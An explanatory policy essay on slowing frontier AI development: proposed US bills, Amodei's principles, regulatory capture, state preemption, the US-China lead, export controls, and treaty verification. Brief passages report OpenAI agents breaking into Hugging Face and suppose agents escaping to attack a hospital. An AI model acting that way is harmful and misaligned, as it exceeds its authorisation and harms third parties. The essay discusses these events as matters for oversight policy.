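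The two laws set very different fines. For a company with 50 billion dollars in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is 1.5 billion dollars. A million-dollar fine under SB 53 is one millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company, so it would hardly affect a decision to race. Bad publicity and a court case might matter more.

Neither the European law nor California's limits how quickly companies can release stronger models. A company that tests, reports and publishes as required can release one every week. European law also focuses on models that companies put on the market, so it may not apply to one that an American company uses only to build its successor. California's law does require large developers to assess the risks of that kind of use.

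### Amodei's five principles

Two months after signing the accord, Amodei outlined what he thinks a federal law should contain. Amodei named five elements:

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Anthropic had long supported such a duty for models that companies release commercially.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies would no longer choose whether to have their safety work examined.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that METR has at Anthropic by consent would become a legal requirement.
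4. **A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period before a company may use a new model to research better ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also address how fast frontier AI as a whole advances.

The first three would extend duties that already exist in California, in Europe or on paper in the White House Accord. The last two are new and depend on the first three. For instance, a regulator can't enforce a 60-day wait unless someone inside the company can see what the new model is doing.

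Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety rule, but he thinks liability alone would not be enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that relying on liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

Anthropic's own lobbying has been less ambitious. In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei asked for limits on pace, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't contain. The essay may mean that Anthropic has changed its mind, but what the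 company supports when Congress negotiates the details will be better evidence.

### Four bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban instead.

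| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar |
| Who decides | Commerce Department, relying on independent verifiers | Commerce Department, relying on independent verifiers | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | Congress, through the ban itself, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
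| What triggers action | An evaluation that finds a model dangerous | A plan to release an advanced model | A plan to use a model, inside or outside the company | Superintelligence, or any of a list of "precursor" traits |
| Release or training | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Government can block release and issue emergency orders to halt | Outlaws the systems and pauses advanced development |
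| Limit on pace | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets one | A pause and a ban instead |
| Status, early December 2026 | Not law | Introduced | Discussion draft | Introduced in September |

The row on release and training matters most for the dangers of 2026. OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a release licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would have come too late. The SAFE AI draft requires tests before a company uses a model internally, which is also when recursive self-improvement would begin.

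It is also the only one of the three regulatory bills that deals with pace directly. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models, and could require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Such a power would probably also cover Amodei's waiting period and a cap on computing power for research.

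The draft doesn't specify how tight those bounds should be. This makes the bounds easier to update as models change, but it leaves the hardest decision to officials, whom the companies would lobby and sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies when a statute is unclear, so it helps that the power is explicit in the draft.

The SAFE AI draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This looks stricter than the reasonable-care standard that Amodei recommends. Under the draft, Hugging Face might only have to show that OpenAI's agents broke in, while Amodei's standard would also require it to show that OpenAI had been careless. The stricter rule gives a company more reason to slow down when nobody knows yet what adequate care would be.

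The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves officials less discretion but has to define what it forbids. According to *Reason*, a magazine critical of the bill, the bill's list of traits would criminalize some of today's AI. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend, but its subject is almost as hard to define, since Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki mean different things by the term.

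None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The SAFE AI draft is the only one of the three regulatory proposals with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

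### Do such rules protect the companies that help write them?

Between 1938 and 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities, and it didn't let one new company become a major national carrier. The board is a standard example of regulatory capture. David Sacks, who still advises the president on AI, suspected frontier companies of wanting something similar when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

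Both companies slowed down a little, but their halts were far shorter than the year or two Amodei considers useful. Sacks could therefore fairly say that they had not yet done what they asked of everyone. But they could not have gone further together without legal risk, because their public statements alone were enough for subscribers to sue them.

The day after the dare, Senator Schiff argued instead, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. Voluntary restraint by the two companies Sacks named would not have bound Meta or Google.

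None of this rules out regulatory capture, because a company can be sincere about the danger and still want rules that favor it. Whether a rule protects the leading companies from competition depends on its design.

Licensing and audit requirements can keep newcomers out because they cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. If compliance costs 10 million dollars a year, a company with 10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, and a company with 50 million spends 20 percent.

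A ceiling on capability reduces the leading company's advantage. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and a ceiling stops it for a year. Its rivals reach the ceiling after three months, and the lead is gone for the other nine. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier also gives followers a chance to catch up. Limits on pace would therefore be a strange choice for Anthropic and OpenAI if their main aim were regulatory capture. A percentage cap on research computing deserves more suspicion, because it favours the largest company.

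Lawmakers usually protect small companies with exemptions. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, set duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. But a laboratory with rich investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything, and would escape those duties. The European threshold depends on compute alone, which tracks danger somewhat better and still exempts the many small companies that only build on other people's models.

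Companies can also capture the rules by keeping them weak. A nonbinding accord can't shut out newcomers, but it can reduce the pressure for a law that would bind the companies behind it. The White House Accord is an example. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, who had discussed it with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win support for it. Both men had opposed a federal oversight plan backed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sacks, who had warned of capture two weeks earlier, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

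Secrecy makes either kind of capture easier. In August the largest developers and the government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models and kept its rules private. Smaller laboratories objected, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Challengers can't prepare to meet rules they aren't allowed to read, and the public can't judge whether those rules are any good.

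Lawmakers need the companies' help because few people elsewhere know how frontier training works, but they can take advice without letting the companies decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause in asking the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. Publishing drafts, using independent testers and setting an expiry date for each exemption would make it harder for a company to slip in a rule that serves only itself.

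### Should federal law override the states?

In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without passing federal rules in their place. Amodei campaigned against the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The dispute continued over bills that do contain federal rules. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

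Supporters of overriding state law reasonably argue that a small company can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. Their case is even stronger for limits on pace. If California required a 90-day wait and Texas required none, a company that did business in both would have to wait 90 days everywhere, because it develops each model once for the whole country, and California would be setting the national pace. In June, OpenAI proposed a middle course in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "reverse federalism".

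Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress overrode SB 53 with a weak law and then did nothing for years, the public would have less protection than before. ARI and its allies asked Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. Amodei takes the same view for most areas, although his company would have to follow the extra state rules.

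Mowshowitz would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only where it covers exactly the same subject, but would allow broader overrides on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. On pacing, a national waiting period could replace a state's waiting period but not its whistleblower protections. Federal proposals have shifted in the states' favor for now. None of the three regulatory bills of December would override stronger state laws, even though one revises the FRONTIER Act, whose original sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

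### Laws that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for these models began a year later. The Commission could not fine their developers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

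The SAFE AI draft is much faster, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. At the rate METR found for most of 2026, log perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time, roughly as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI models that began to solve open problems in mathematics. At the slower rate of earlier years, it would fall by only 0.03. Nobody knows which rate will continue, so Congress can't know whether 18 months is a short wait or most of the time available.

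Some delay is useful because a new regulator needs time to hire people who understand frontier training, and the companies are competing for the same people with much higher pay. Officials who set a limit in a hurry might also choose the wrong measure, as they would have by capping pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Lawmakers can shorten the rest of the delay by writing a simple first rule into the statute, such as a fixed waiting period, and letting the regulator replace it when it has a better one.

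The companies could also follow the rules before they become binding. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the wait, and the auditors that six companies promised to hire by the end of December could check whether others do the same. The SAFE AI draft would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt dangerous work. But for about a year and a half, the government probably could not make companies slow down to prevent an emergency.

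## Companies and countries outside the agreement

An American law could bind Amazon or Meta without their consent, but Congress has no authority over Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing whose Kimi models anyone can download. This gives opponents of a slowdown their best argument, which is that if American companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on, the Chinese companies will catch up and then lead. The most capable AI would then come from developers who never agreed to any safeguards, and what the American companies had learned about safety would protect people only if those developers chose to use it.

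Dario Amodei largely accepts this. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead and endanger national security.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, so that Chinese companies will reach today's American level in *L* months. If the Americans cut their pace to a fraction *p* of their rivals', they lose 1 − *p* months of their lead every month. The lead lasts

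*L* / (1 − *p*) months.

| Lead today | At 50% of the rival's pace | At 80% | At 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | 75 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 30 months | 150 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | 300 months |

If research continued with the older model, a 75-day waiting period between models could slow progress to about 80 percent of its normal pace, and a 14-day wait to about 96 percent. American companies could therefore follow mild limits for years before anyone caught up.

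But even with milder limits, the time gained equals the lead, as it does for a company that pauses alone. A country with a six-month lead will be six months behind its original schedule when its rival catches up, whether it worked at half pace for 12 months or at 80 percent for 30. Amodei has written that the American lead seldom exceeds six to twelve months. American companies acting without China could therefore gain the year or two he hopes for only if their lead were at the very top of that range, and doing so would use up their whole lead.

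### Estimates of the lead

Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

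The 93 days include the 29 since Moonshot published the model's weights, and the figure will grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, when the gap was only 52 days. The gap looked even smaller on another Artificial Analysis index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53.

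Other tests give longer lags. On its capability index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of 16 October. In cyber tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

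The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a Chinese company could have done so too.

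The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips Huawei could have had. In November, Epoch AI calculated that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI also found that Google had a data centre of almost exactly Horinger's size in August 2024, and that the record size doubles every seven months. Horinger is therefore more than two years behind the biggest American sites.

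### Why the sum is too simple

Chinese models are months behind American ones, even though Chinese data centres are years behind. This may be because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They can read published research, steal secrets, or train a model on the answers of a stronger one (*distillation*). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen.

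If that explanation is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage of American rules, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Suppose American companies go at half pace and Chinese companies, with less to copy, fall to 75 percent of their former pace. The gap then closes by a quarter of a month each month, so a six-month lead lasts 24 months, instead of the 12 it would last if Chinese companies kept their former pace. By the time the lead is gone, the slowdown has delayed American companies by 12 months instead of six, which is twice the length of the lead.

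Alternatively, Chinese companies may need less computing power to reach the same level, in which case they would keep going at full speed. Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence of this in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, a predecessor of the current Kimi. A third possibility is that the biggest single site is a poor measure, because a company can use several smaller ones or rent computers abroad. Nobody has worked out how much each explanation contributes, and how long the United States could safely slow down depends heavily on the answer.

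Catching up is also easier than passing. A company that catches the leader has nobody left to copy and must use its own chips to find further improvements. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model. That claim became harder to defend in October, when a model from the Chinese company Moonshot came second on a respected index, though the result does not show that Moonshot could have led the field itself.

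It is also unclear how much damage being overtaken would do. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. If nobody, including China, could control such a system, a Chinese lead would endanger China as well, which gives Beijing its own reason to be careful.

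### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit what restraint can achieve even if no foreign company ever takes the lead. Suppose the frontier companies hold back a dangerous capability and open-weight models are six months behind. If the open-weight developers keep going, anyone with enough computers will have the capability about six months later. Restraint would give the frontier companies those six months to prepare defences, such as fixing the software flaws that the new models can exploit.

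Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks it was given. Its developer, Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu. Epoch AI found that a later version, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

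Developers of open-weight models can also hold back a capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports, citing Moonshot's announcement, that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Someone with the weights may be able to restore that ability, but doing so takes expertise and computing power, so fewer people will have it.

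Companies that publish their weights have commercial reasons to do so. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July, because it did not have enough computers to serve them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread far beyond Moonshot's. Under an agreement to keep its weights private, Moonshot would therefore lose much of its reach unless it also got access to more chips.

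### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are meant to lengthen the American lead by keeping Chinese companies short of computing power. Huawei can make its own chips, but it lacks enough of the fast memory they need. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, when Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two 2028 gaps means Huawei will produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach about 11 percent.

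Selling chips to China could undo much of this. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would be enough for 37 data centres the size of Horinger.

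Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". These aims are in tension. If both countries cut their pace in half, a six-month lead becomes a twelve-month lead, because the follower needs twice as long to cover the same distance. The Chinese government would be agreeing to stay behind for longer, and American controls would make it harder to catch up afterwards. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

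The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence wins. A government that hears this from its rival has good reason to hurry. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and the more chips it makes at home, the harder it will be for other countries to count them when checking an agreement.

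The controls do give Washington something to bargain with. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The threat works only if China believes Washington would drop it in return for restraint. Washington could, for example, release chips in stages to data centres that inspectors can visit, and stop deliveries if China broke the agreement. But it could not take back chips it had already delivered, so if the deal collapsed, the American lead would be shorter than before.

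The form of the limit also matters. China would probably prefer a cap on capability, because that would let countries that are behind catch up. An American government that cares most about its lead would probably prefer that all countries slow development by the same amount.

### What governments have said

Trump refused in September to put "brakes" on American AI. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, mentions rumours that some of Trump's advisers wanted him to act. On 24 September Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two governments reached an understanding on sharing information about AI dangers. It includes a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, for example, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The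 understanding does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Chinese officials also talk about brakes, but mainly to argue for safety rules. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Huawei, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. None of these was an offer to slow down. Smith thinks people who want a slowdown still have to make China "properly scared".

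Some Chinese commentators see American calls for restraint as a commercial tactic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June statement.

The way Americans describe China may also make cooperation harder. Amodei called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" in the essay that proposed talks with it. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after that. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. That study did not look at political leaders, who have often negotiated with governments they denounced.

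Other governments are looking for a wider forum. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Britain plans to use the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries an agreement needs most, but its declarations are not binding.

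### From narrow bans to a speed limit

Amodei imagines a series of international agreements that would start with bans on narrow dangerous uses of AI, which should be easiest to accept, and work up to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He compares them to missile treaties, which rivals signed although they did not trust each other.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would belong near the bottom of the ladder. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start there. Neither country would have to give up anything it openly wants, but cheating would be very hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. If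 AI let a smaller team do such work, it would be even harder to detect. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls proposals for such an agreement "disconnected from reality". But even an unverified ban could help against terrorists, because both governments want to stop them and could share warnings.

A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check. Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger shows that outsiders can measure a large data centre without entering it. The first missile treaties also limited things that could be counted from satellite images. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted more. A cap on data centres would similarly encourage developers to get more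 out of every chip.

A speed limit on self-improvement is at the top of the ladder because someone has to read a company's internal records to check it. American companies have only recently let a few American evaluators do that, and China would want people it trusts to have the same access. Anthropic, OpenAI and their Chinese counterparts would all worry about exposing their secrets.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted each other's inspectors at sensitive sites. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But governments can be slow to react when a country cheats on a treaty. The United States says that Russia began testing a banned missile in 2008. It did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014 or leave the treaty until 2019.

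Eleven years was tolerable for missiles because a few extra ones made little difference. The Soviet Union was allowed about 1,600 land-based launchers in 1972, and ten hidden ones would have added well under 1 percent. Unlike missiles, AI might be able to improve itself. If a few months of secret research made a country's AI much faster at doing so, a violation could matter long before diplomats resolved the dispute.

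### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, wants to skip the ladder. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous progress while people kept using current, safe AI. It has three main parts:

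1. Nobody may train a model with more than a trillion trillion operations, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk.
2. Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100 chips must keep it in a declared place where inspectors can monitor its use.
3. Research that leads towards superintelligence, or that would make the treaty harder to verify, becomes illegal.

The exemption for small clusters is not very dangerous, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of their full speed would take about five years to reach the limit on training. A secret cluster of 5,000 H100s would take six days. At Horinger's level of efficiency, it would use about 10 megawatts, and a government could easily disguise it as a factory. Satellites would not be enough to find such clusters, so the coalition would have to track chips from the few plants that make them and account for the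 millions already sold.

The ban on research is meant to stop better methods from weakening the limit on training, as they would weaken any fixed limit on compute. Research is also the hardest part to police, since developing a new idea may take only a few people and a small experiment. Scher and colleagues would rely on several sources of evidence at once, and they concede that new development methods could weaken the agreement. The agreement would also require more of China and the United States than either has shown any willingness to give.

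### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how countries could deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country which sees a rival making such an attempt will sabotage it. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, and escalate to open cyberattacks or even bombing data centres. Since each country knows this, the threat should deter both from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

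This arrangement contains no promises to break, but each country still has to detect a dangerous project in time, mostly through spies, hackers and satellites. Both sides could see a nuclear missile launch within minutes, whereas the start of recursive self-improvement might look like normal data-centre activity from outside.

Mistakes would be worse than under a treaty. If a country had a 5 percent chance each month of misreading its rival's work and attacking, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within two years would be 71 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make their intentions clearer, open data centres to some scrutiny and build them far from cities. The first two steps would also help verify an agreement, so governments that rely on deterrence have reason to develop much the same tools as governments that want a treaty.

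### How much checking is enough

In early 1963, the number of inspections was all that divided the United States and the Soviet Union on a complete ban on nuclear tests, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept three. If a country hid one underground test among 50 suspicious tremors, seven random inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 percent chance. The difference, by itself, would have given neither government much security.

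In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They could detect the banned tests from a distance, so they needed no inspectors. Underground tests went on for decades. A similar AI treaty would limit huge training runs first and leave research inside the companies unrestricted, although recursive self-improvement would happen there.

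Panda (2026), who studies nuclear weapons, warns in *Trust, but P(verify)* against designing verification for the worst imaginable case. A system that has to catch every violation may never satisfy anyone, but one that catches the large violations soon enough can still make cheating not worth the risk. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes how the two countries might combine several verification methods after a frightening accident made them willing to try.

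Waiting for the accident before working out verification methods would waste the opportunity. Panda calls for the technical work to begin now, even though a deal looks unlikely, and proposes that experts hold an exchange on verification. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, five years before their governments signed a partial test ban treaty.
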